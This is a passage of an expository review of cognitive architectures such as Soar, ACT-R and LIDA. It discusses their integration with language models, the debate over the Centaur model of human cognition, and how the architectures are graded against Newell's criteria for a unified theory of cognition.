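The agent then plans how to reach the goal, and chunking turns the plan into rules, as in Rosie's other lessons. Kirk and colleagues compared STARS with prompts that contained good examples but involved no checking:

| Task | Objects | Success with prompts alone | Success with STARS | User's words needed for full success, prompts alone | User's words needed for full success, STARS |
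|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise the office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

The total word counts understate how much effort STARS saves the user, because they include the commands. In the kitchen, besides the 76 words of commands, the user needed 327 words of corrections and confirmations with prompts alone and 51 with STARS.

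In the office, collecting more answers from GPT-3 without checking them gave a success rate of 21%, and letting GPT-4 choose among them made no difference. Checking the answers raised the rate to 64%, and then letting GPT-4 choose among them raised it to 93%. The kitchen was harder because the agent couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, the success rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

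After learning a task with the user's help, the agent could repeat it perfectly from a two-word command, without consulting the language model. This is an advantage of storing the result as rules. But the researchers tested the agent only in simulation and ran most conditions only once. They didn't compare STARS directly with other robots that use language models, because those learn sequences of actions instead of goals. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also far behind the models of late 2026, so the 70% failure rate is a poor guide to how often a current model would need correcting.

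In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) gave the language model a larger role. It converts a plain-language description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system can use. Until then, a person generally had to do this conversion, as R1-Soar's designers did when they divided computer configuration into states and operators.

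### ACT-R's decisions inside a language model

Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive LLMs*, reversed the arrangement by training a language model on decisions made by ACT-R. In their task, one stage of a production line takes 40 seconds and the next takes 44, and a manager has to cut four seconds from one of them while adding as few defects as possible. They wrote an ACT-R model that moves from novice to expert strategies as it learns which ones work best, and ran it for 2,012 decisions. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 by continuing its training on these decisions.

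The result, LLM-ACTR, correctly predicted 66% of the ACT-R decisions held back for testing. Random guessing scored 48%, and Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored 36%. The Llama 2 score is a weak baseline, because there were only two options and reversing all of its answers would have scored about 64%. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of the unmodified Llama 2, and the classifier scored 64%, so fine-tuning seems to have added very little.

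There is also little evidence that the language model learned to reason as ACT-R does. When the classifier had to identify the strategy as well as the decision, its accuracy fell to 42%. Adding 240 full records of the ACT-R model's reasoning produced no significant improvement. LLM-ACTR also predicts a simulation's decisions rather than people's, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ACT-R model itself still needs more detailed human data. The experiment therefore can't establish that LLM-ACTR makes decisions as people do.

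Designers could instead leave the language model unchanged and use ACT-R's activation equation to choose which stored notes to give it, favouring recent and often-used ones. An agent with this kind of memory would forget roughly as people do, which could help it predict what a person will forget. Such a memory would be less useful in an agent that has to remember every requirement of a long project.

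### Language models as programmers

Writing an ACT-R or Soar model takes specialised skill, and the two architectures can't run each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the architectures, six times in each direction. The first drafts had syntax-error rates of 67% and 72%. An expert pointed out the mistakes, such as a missing buffer condition, and ChatGPT tried again. All the translations eventually worked, after an average of 2.5 rounds from ACT-R to Soar and 2.2 in the other direction.

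The counting task avoids most of the difficulties of translating between architectures, such as having to write extra ACT-R rules to get the effect of Soar's automatic substates. The researchers tested whether each translation ran, preserved the logic of the task and counted correctly. These tests aren't enough for a psychological model, because two programs can give the same answers while predicting different delays and errors.

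Other researchers have used language models to write Soar rules from scratch. An online survey, *Cognitive Architectures*, reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined a rule generator with a critic and achieved a success rate of over 86% on benchmark tasks.

A model checker could catch some of the mistakes in such programs. Ganeriwala and colleagues used no language model in their separate work on verification, and they found translating by hand tedious and error-prone. Combining the two lines of work would make sense, since a language model can produce many drafts quickly and a model checker can reject faulty ones without an expert reading each.

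### Borrowing and resemblance

Ideas have also passed from the architectures to language-model agents. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed CoALA, a framework that describes an agent by its memories, possible actions and decision cycle. They compare language models to production rules, which originated as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A production specifies one possible change to a string, while a language model assigns probabilities to many possible additions to a text. Production systems needed an architecture to control which rule acted and when, so Sumers and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of control could turn a language model into an agent.

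*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* documents its borrowing by citing Laird's work on Soar, the original research on chunking and the paper on PAT, the algebra tutor. It is harder to tell how much its framework has influenced the agents people use. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that designs from cognitive science and AI have "begun to percolate" into existing agents, and that these designs are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones. But this claim covers a much wider literature than the work on Soar and ACT-R.

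Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that the main developers of general AI largely ignore the architectures and measure progress by benchmark scores. They accept that agent designers have paid more attention to them. One of their examples is a catalogue by Wray, Kirk and Laird of "cognitive design patterns", which recur in both the older architectures and language-model agents. Wray, Kirk and Laird also use the patterns to identify what the newer agents lack.

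According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a language-model agent considers its current state, acts through a tool, observes the result and revises its next decision. Soar's decision cycle is similar, but so is the behaviour of almost any system that has to act in a changing environment, as Franklin pointed out in making the case for LIDA. The similarity is therefore not in itself evidence of influence. Showing that designers borrowed from an architecture requires a citation or an account from them, as there is for CoALA.

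Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose a system in which many associations stay active in the background and a mechanism passes only the most important to deliberate processing. This resembles LIDA's competition for the broadcast, but their paper reports no working system.

### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but a more general method later overtakes these programs by using more computing power, usually for search or learning. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

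The most capable general agents of late 2026, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, rely on large trained models and not on Soar, ACT-R or LIDA. All three projects aimed to reach broad competence by working out which memories, processes and learning mechanisms a mind needs. So far, training a large network on a lot of data has been far more successful.

Sutton's argument counts most clearly against hand-written knowledge, such as TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules, which covered only military aviation. The argument counts less clearly against Soar's architecture, because search and chunking are general methods that contain no knowledge of any particular task. But chunking mostly summarises reasoning that the agent can already do. More computing power lets a Soar agent search further, but doesn't give it a way to absorb the knowledge in a library. Language models could absorb that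 knowledge, which is probably the main reason they overtook Soar.

Defenders of architectures still have a point, since a language model alone isn't an agent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation* describes competence as depending increasingly on how the whole system carries out a task, not only on the model's individual responses. Designers still have to decide what the agent remembers, which tools it has and when it should reconsider a plan. Research on Soar and ACT-R may help with these decisions, but the system's knowledge would still come mostly from training.

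None of this shows how people think, so a program that writes better code doesn't refute ACT-R as a theory of human cognition. A language model designed to predict human behaviour challenges ACT-R more directly.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented their model, Centaur, as a step towards the unified theory that Newell had called for. They assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and described every trial in plain language. For a gambling task, the text records which slot machine the person chose each time and how many points they won or lost, and the model has to predict the next choice.

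The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They left these parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. This took about five days on a single graphics processor. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, using the average negative log-likelihood:

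NLL = −(1/N) Σ_n ln p_n

Here N is the number of choices and p_n is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Scores are comparable only within a row of this table, since the experiments differ in how predictable people are:

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
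| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The score of 0.44 in the first row means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model.

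Predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment, because the model always sees the person's actual earlier choices. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. In one gambling task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among people. Like people, Centaur was worse at predicting an artificial player's choices than a person's, with 35% accuracy versus 64% in a study of economic games.

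### Prediction without a mechanism

Several ACT-R researchers, including Lebiere, co-wrote a reply, *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025). It points out that Centaur wasn't compared with any models built in ACT-R or Soar, so it hasn't beaten the architectures directly. The paper also rejects the claim that Centaur meets most of Newell's criteria for a theory of mind. It accepts that Centaur uses language and a great deal of knowledge, but notes that Centaur stops learning once training ends and doesn't specify how long any mental process takes. Centaur can print a response time of 753 milliseconds, but only as the next piece of text.

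Their main objection is that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanisms of thought. A theory such as ACT-R rules out some results, such as memories of events becoming easier to retrieve merely because time has passed. Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern as readily as real data. Roberts and Pashler made the same demand of ACT-R, that a theory which fits data well should also rule some results out. This test strongly favours ACT-R's activation equation, but it favours ACT-R models in general less, since Trafton and colleagues concede that someone could program ACT-R to simulate any set of data.

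Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a related gap in a task where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded. Centaur reproduces the spread of human behaviour but has no explicit mechanism for evaluating a first move by planning ahead. Musslick (2025) argues instead that a simulator of human participants doesn't need to explain how they think but must reliably generate the patterns found in experiments, which Centaur doesn't yet do.

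Another worry is that Centaur may predict choices without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the person's earlier choices. Some of its success must therefore come from patterns in the sequence of responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But Centaur did best with the full text, so it also used some of the other information.

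In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined this more closely with fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the format of each trial but replaced the details of what the person saw and the feedback they received with generic text. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance. The result is good evidence that such models use the content of an experiment, although the study didn't test Centaur itself in this way.

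Oh and Gobet also found that size mattered little for familiar experiments. With enough additional trainable parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model could match their reproduction of Centaur, which had 70 billion. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better. Fine-tuning was much less reliable on these experiments, where only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model not trained on human choices.

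Oh and Gobet don't consider these models theories in the sense that ACT-R and Soar are. They suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted at all, which would show how far a theory still has to improve. Binz and colleagues had already done something similar with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a reader can understand it.

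*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) presents this method as a way of using predictions to develop better explanations. ACT-R researchers could also use it, by looking for behaviour that Centaur predicts and their models do not. Comparing Centaur with ACT-R models on the same experiments would be more informative than further argument about whether Centaur is a theory.

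### What the architectures still offer

Orr and colleagues object that Centaur can't learn after training or remember past events beyond the text it is given. This is a fair criticism of Centaur, but it applies less to current agents, which can keep records outside the language model. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that analyses an agent's completed tasks, identifies which decisions led to success or failure, and extracts tips for future use. This is a form of learning from experience, even though the model doesn't change.

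Soar's learning still has an advantage, because a learned rule acts whenever its conditions match, while a written tip helps only if the agent retrieves it and the model follows it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation* also notes that what one language-model agent learns often stays tied to that agent, so another may have to use considerable resources to rediscover it. Soar has much the same problem, since what Rosie learns is also tied to Rosie.

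Laird, Wray and colleagues, who design Soar, suggest in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* that Soar could have a memory based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This transformer would learn continuously from the agent's experience, whereas developers normally train transformers in advance on a fixed collection of data. If it worked, it would combine Soar's learning during a task with a network's ability to generalise, but the paper includes no tests of the idea.

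Explanation is a clearer strength of the architectures. A programmer can trace a Soar or ACT-R decision to the rules and memories that produced it. Language-model agents also leave records, including their actions and written reasoning, and the system for extracting tips uses these to diagnose mistakes. But the reason a model writes may not be the cause of its decision. When an agent combines an architecture with a language model, its decisions can be only partly explained. The STARS agent's records can show that it rejected a goal because the dish rack was too awkward to grab, but not why GPT-3 suggested moving the rack.

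Symbolic rules are also easier to verify. Langenfeld and others, cited by Ganeriwala and colleagues, translated ACT-R models into a form that a program could check for faults such as deadlocks. Nobody can check every possible response of a large language model this way, although people can often check its results, for example by testing code it has written. In a combined agent, formal guarantees would cover the rules but not the knowledge the language model supplies. STARS checks whether the robot can carry out a suggestion, but the user still has to decide whether the mug belongs in the cupboard.

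## The cases compared against the authors' own criteria

Newell drew up two lists, one in 1980 and one in 1990, each with 13 criteria that an architecture must meet to count as a theory of the human mind. He hoped that having to satisfy a full list would stop researchers from losing sight of the mind as a whole.

Newell graded Soar on the second list himself. Anderson and Lebiere's *The Newell Test*, in the 2003 volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, a family of neural-network models of thought. In 2022 Laird graded Soar again and printed Newell's verdicts beside the new ones. In this table, a dash means that there is no grade or answer to report:

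| Criterion | Soar (Newell, 1990) | Soar (Laird, 2022) | ACT-R (2003) | Connectionism (2003) | LIDA (its designers' answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave flexibly | Yes | Yes | Better | Mixed | — |
| Adapt behaviour to goals | Yes | Yes | Better | Better | — |
| Operate in real time | Yes | Yes | Best | Worse | Cycles of 200–300 ms |
| Cope with a rich, changing environment | Yes | Yes | Better | Mixed | — |
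| Use vast knowledge | — | — | Mixed | Worse | — |
| Use symbols (2003: combine knowledge) | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Worse | — |
| Use language | No | Partial | Worse | Better | No model yet |
| Learn | Yes | Partial | Better | Better | Mostly conceptual |
| Develop as a child does | — | — | Worse | Better | — |
| Act autonomously in a community | No | Partial | — | — | — |
| Be self-aware | No | No | Worse | Worse | Functional consciousness only |
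| Be realisable in a brain | — | — | Worse | Best | Not a model of brains |
| Arise through evolution | — | — | Worst | Worst | — |

The scales differ. Laird's "yes" means Soar agents have the ability to a significant extent, "partial" means some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" means none has. Anderson and Lebiere ranked each theory's results on the criteria against one another, with a fixed quota of one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". "Better" therefore means that ACT-R did better on that criterion than on most others, not that it beat connectionism. They had planned to give ACT-R letter grades, but reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, and they didn't think it right to grade a competitor against their own theory. The quota forced them to name ACT-R's weaknesses, but it also means readers can't use the table to tell which architecture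 is ahead.

ACT-R received its "best" grade because every step in a model has a predicted duration. Anderson and Lebiere report that their undergraduates were building models that predicted absolute response times without estimating any constants. Language was graded "worse" because ACT-R's models covered only fragments of it, and nobody knew whether the architecture could process sentences as fast as people do. Knowledge was graded "mixed" because no ACT-R model used nearly as much knowledge as a person has. The low grade for the brain is out of date, since most of the group's imaging work came later.

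Anderson later made a stronger claim about self-awareness. The University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), a course handout, includes a 2007 passage in which Anderson equates consciousness with the contents of ACT-R's buffers and is "willing to declare ACT-R conscious". Anderson also calls this ACT-R's version of global workspace theory, the theory behind LIDA. The claim does little to improve ACT-R's grade, because the 2003 criterion requires working accounts of phenomena such as subliminal perception and metacognition, which a definition of consciousness doesn't provide.

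Franklin, D'Mello and Madl call LIDA a "plausible candidate" for a unified framework of cognition. Their answers are hard to rate on the same scale because so much of LIDA was still only planned.

### Laird's two doubts

Laird agrees with Newell on six of the nine items that both graded. He raised the grades for language and for life in a community from "no" to "partial", mainly because of Rosie and the agents that work in teams. He lowered the grade for learning, although Soar gained several ways to learn after 1990. His reasons are that a programmer still has to design an agent with learning in mind, and that Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories, general facts or what its own actions will do.

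Laird left out four of Newell's items as mainly biological and added six others. He gives Soar a "yes" for using images and spatial models, using diverse kinds of knowledge, and reasoning about the past and future. He gives it a "partial" for metacognition and emotion, and a "no" for common sense. In all, Soar gets eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". (Laird refers to 16 items, but his numbering skips one, so there are 15.) Some of the evidence behind the "yes" grades is substantial. Soar has controlled more than 20 real robots, some agents have run for 30 days without a break, and it can keep decisions to about 50 milliseconds with millions of items in memory.

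Laird writes that an optimist would put this well past halfway, but that after 40 years of work on Soar it still "feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". One of Laird's two explanations is that most of the grades record whether an ability exists, and researchers tend to treat a few examples as proof that it will work for any task. For instance, Rosie can replay a lesson from episodic memory, which supports the "yes" for reasoning about the past but doesn't show that a Soar agent could use its past in a negotiation or a medical diagnosis. Laird says that many of the grades would be "partial" at most on a harsher reading.

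Anderson and Lebiere's evidence has the same weakness. They list ACT-R models of inference, induction, metaphor and analogy, and describe them all as small, circumscribed demonstrations. They also cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that anyone can rig a system to produce a particular inference, but it is hard to get all such inferences from one system that wasn't designed for any of them in particular.

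Laird's other explanation is that a Soar agent can't "bootstrap" itself to broad competence without a person guiding it closely, which is also Rosie's main limitation. Anderson and Lebiere reached nearly the same conclusion about ACT-R. When Paul Verschure, one of their commentators, complained that ACT-R models don't explain where their knowledge comes from, they replied that this was probably where ACT-R compared worst with connectionism, and called a system that builds itself from experience one of the "holy grails" of the field. The gap is probably real, since the designers of two rival architectures each acknowledged it in their own work. Language models later filled it by training on text.

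### The systems side by side

The grades describe architectures, but people only ever test particular systems. This table leaves out the Common Model, which isn't a running system:

| System | Who supplied the knowledge | What it learned | Sense of "human-level" tested | Who judged it | Did it enter use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Soar | Programmers | Shortcuts, mostly for repeated orders | Doing part of a job | Its developers | No |
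| ACT-R algebra model | Modellers | Faster recall and new rules | Matching human data | Its developers | No, a research model |
| Cognitive tutors | Researchers | Estimates of each student's skills | None directly | Outside trials and reviewers | Yes, in schools |
| TacAir-Soar | Developers, from expert pilots | Almost nothing | Doing a job | Military users | Yes, in simulations |
| IDA | Programmers | Essentially nothing | Doing a job | Navy detailers, in tests | Very likely not |
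| LIDA's four agents | Programmers | Nothing in these tests | Matching human data | Their developers | No, research models |
| ACT-R drone pilot | Developers | No improvement over missions | Doing a job | Researchers, with student teams | Experiments only |
| ACT-R/E robots | Developers | Where to look and where to hide | Matching human data | Their developers | Demonstrations only |
| Rosie | Programmers, then a teacher | Words, tasks and games | Range, within limits | Its developers | Research only |
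| Soar with GPT-3 | Programmers, GPT-3 and a user | Goals and rules for chores | Doing a job | Its developers | Simulation only |

Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) call cognitive architectures in some ways the antithesis of expert systems, because architectures aim for breadth and expert systems for skill in one narrow field. The two systems that clearly went into use, TacAir-Soar and the tutors, look more like expert systems, since each worked in a single field with rules that people had written for it. Rosie comes closest to the breadth that Langley and colleagues describe, but researchers have taught it, either directly or through scripts.

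This is partly a matter of what customers want. An air force that buys a simulated opponent needs it to fly well on the first day, and a school needs a tutor that already knows algebra. But it means that practical success is little evidence for the more ambitious claims. Another overview titled *Cognitive Architectures* makes a related point about TacAir-Soar as a model of human psychology, which is that programmers typically give these systems their knowledge for a task, and people don't acquire knowledge that way. A model can therefore behave like a pilot without explaining how a person becomes one.

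Outsiders mostly judged whether a system did its job. When the claim was a match with human data, the developers usually made the comparison themselves, often with data they had already seen. The air-traffic comparison that the US Air Force sponsored was an exception, and its models did badly on data the modellers hadn't seen. None of the ten cases included an outside test of range, the sense of "human-level" that matters most for general intelligence.

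### Is an architecture a theory?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a large set of commentaries on Newell's book in 1992. Suppes (1992), in *Problem Spaces, Language and Connectionism*, considered the book's account of language at most "a very general prolegomenon" to a future theory. The record of Newell's reply, *SOAR as a unified theory of cognition* (1992), lists a commentary by Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce whose title describes Soar as "a world view, not a theory". Steven Vere, who was more sympathetic, warned that specialists in every field would defend their territory against a general theory, in an "attack of the killer bees". He proposed a cognitive decathlon in which entrants would compete against other all-rounders on total score, without having to beat the specialists at any single event.

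Suppes had a point about language, as Newell conceded with his "no". Hunt and Luce raise a harder problem in their title, because a world view can survive any experiment. Cooper and Shallice took up this problem in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They called Soar an impressive body of research, but concluded that it was "ill specified" as a psychological theory and didn't stand up to close empirical scrutiny as a unified theory.

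Part of the difficulty is the problem of irrelevant specification, the need to separate the theory from details that only the program requires. Soar's move from one long-term memory to three is an example. If the number of memories was part of the theory, the designers gave up a central claim when they changed it. Otherwise, a one-memory model's fit to human data was never evidence that people have a single long-term memory. Unless designers decide in advance which details belong to the theory, they can count each success for the theory and blame each failure on the program.

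Newell's answer drew on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists shouldn't abandon a research programme over one failed prediction. They protect its core ideas and revise the rest, and the programme is healthy as long as the revisions lead to new discoveries. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, describes this as an attempt to sidestep the charge that nobody can directly falsify an architecture. Cooper thinks the answer can work if researchers follow Lakatos's principles in earnest, and that Newell followed them only loosely. That seems right. Lakatos's defence requires a stated core, and ACT-R's one-rule limit and activation equations serve as one better than most of what Soar's designers have committed to.

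### Replies to the Newell Test

The same problem came up in the commentaries on Anderson and Lebiere's article, where Prasad Tadepalli argued that an architecture, like a programming language, can express almost any theory and so explains very little. The example was ACT-R's model of how children learn the English past tense. Irregular verbs tend to be common, and in the model this is because only common words gain enough activation for a child to recall their irregular forms. But any system that learns from noisy examples needs more of them to learn an exception, so the explanation may not depend on ACT-R. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that people should ask more often whether a result depends on the architecture, but answered that their model also did things rival models couldn't.

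Niels Taatgen, who had built that model with Anderson, wanted the test to penalise theories for what they wrongly allow. A theory of language, for example, should also rule out languages that no one speaks. Roberts and Pashler made much the same demand of good fits.

Richard Young's suggestion is the most useful for comparing the cases. Young pointed out that a programmer can force an architecture to do nearly anything, and proposed giving the architecture credit only when the model is "compliant", meaning that it lets the architecture guide the behaviour. R1-Soar's look-ahead was compliant because Soar created the subgoals without instructions, but TacAir-Soar's workaround for pursuing two goals at once was not. The same test would count against an ACT-R pilot with a special buffer for altitude limits. Anderson and Lebiere accepted that Young's idea improved on their own criterion for flexible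 behaviour, though Young hadn't yet defined how to measure compliance.

Others objected to the list itself. Clancey, in *The Newell Test Should Commit to Diagnosing Dysfunctions*, wanted theories to explain slips and other odd behaviour as well as success. Anderson and Lebiere agreed, but thought theories first had to explain how the mind works when nothing goes wrong. Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord declared the computational approach dead, partly because no ordinary computer program could converse as well as a toddler. That argument no longer holds, because of language models rather than ACT-R or Soar.

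Anderson and Lebiere also acknowledged that the largest omission from Newell's lists was accuracy. The lists cover what a mind can do, but not whether a theory correctly predicts people's behaviour. The two suggested giving accuracy half the weight in any final assessment. This weighting would help ACT-R a great deal and LIDA very little.

### Counting abilities across the field

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), the broadest outside assessment, estimates that about 300 cognitive architectures exist. It narrows these to 84 that had working software, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, of which 49 were still in active development. It also collects more than 900 practical projects. Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are among the few architectures that appear in most earlier surveys and catalogues, which mention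 most of the others only briefly.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos set out to be neutral, and recorded what each architecture had done without ranking the results. They also faced a version of Cooper and Shallice's problem, because publications often gave too little detail to show whether an ability came from the architecture or from code written for one project. Rosie can see, for example, but Soar has no perceptual system for physical sensors, so Rosie's developers had to add one. The survey therefore credits an architecture with everything its agents have done. Its tables are a good guide to what researchers have tried, but they will tend to overstate the abilities of the oldest architectures, whose users have had decades to write additional code.

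### How the communities lasted

Few research programs in AI last forty years, and continued military funding helped make that possible. The Office of Naval Research supported *The Newell Test*, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Laird's 2022 account of Soar. Soar is also free and open source, so people can use it without joining the project. The project's *Publications* list includes work from 2024 and 2025 on lane changes in self-driving cars, underwater navigation, teams of drones and help for factory workers. Much of this work comes from groups with no obvious tie to Michigan.

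ACT-R's group put more effort into teaching. Its summer school, typically two weeks long, has run since 1994 and probably explains why so many people outside Pittsburgh have built and tested ACT-R models. An informal estimate from the early 2020s put the number of regular users at about 100, which had changed little in a decade or more. LIDA depended much more on one laboratory, and its publication list ends in 2023, the year Franklin died.

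A hundred people is a good number for a specialised tool but a small one for a theory of the whole mind. ACT-R has more support from human data than Soar or LIDA, yet most cognitive scientists never use it. If it is as good as its supporters think, its limited use needs explaining.

Some of the reasons are practical. The main version is written in Lisp, which few students now learn. The constraints also take getting used to. To add two numbers, a student's model has to recall the answer or count up to it, as a person would, rather than use the computer's own arithmetic, and each step takes time. Writing a new model for a single experiment is quicker and often more fun. The early ACT-R models also dealt mostly with letters and numbers on a screen, so a psychologist who studied emotion or physical intuition could reasonably ignore them. In 2003 ACT-R still had no model of deductive reasoning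 and no adequate mechanisms for mental imagery, emotion or motivation.

Newell wanted a unified theory so that findings would build on one another. But a hundred ACT-R models of a hundred tasks don't combine into one model that can do all of them, because each has its own rules and goals and modellers generally write them as separate programs. The models do share equations and, ideally, constants, which is an advance on a hundred unrelated theories. Still, a researcher who adopts ACT-R has to accept its constraints from the start, even though a single working mind remains a long way off.

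### A foundation for general intelligence?

The designers offered their architectures as foundations. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list Soar, ACT-R and LIDA among the few architectures whose developers explicitly pursued artificial general intelligence. Laird presented Soar's new memories at the first conference on the subject in 2008, and Soar's researchers had papers at the same conference series in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The three were standard reference points in that community, and survey writers felt they had to justify including newer projects but not these three.

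Most of the evidence that people treated the architectures as a basis for general intelligence, and not only as a reference point, comes from their own designers or from surveys of architectures. The rest of AI was already taking a different approach. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe researchers at Facebook who in the mid-2010s proposed developing intelligent machines by starting with just two abilities, communication and learning, whereas Newell had listed thirteen requirements. Google DeepMind was also pursuing general AI through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data.

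Kotseruba and Tsotsos left this work out of their survey. They acknowledged that deep-learning systems had shown cognitive abilities in limited domains, but said these systems were not yet a unified model of intelligence. They expected deep learning to play "some role" in future architectures. The exclusion was fair by their definition, and their prediction was cautious in 2016. Within a decade, deep learning had largely taken the central role and cognitive architectures a supporting one.
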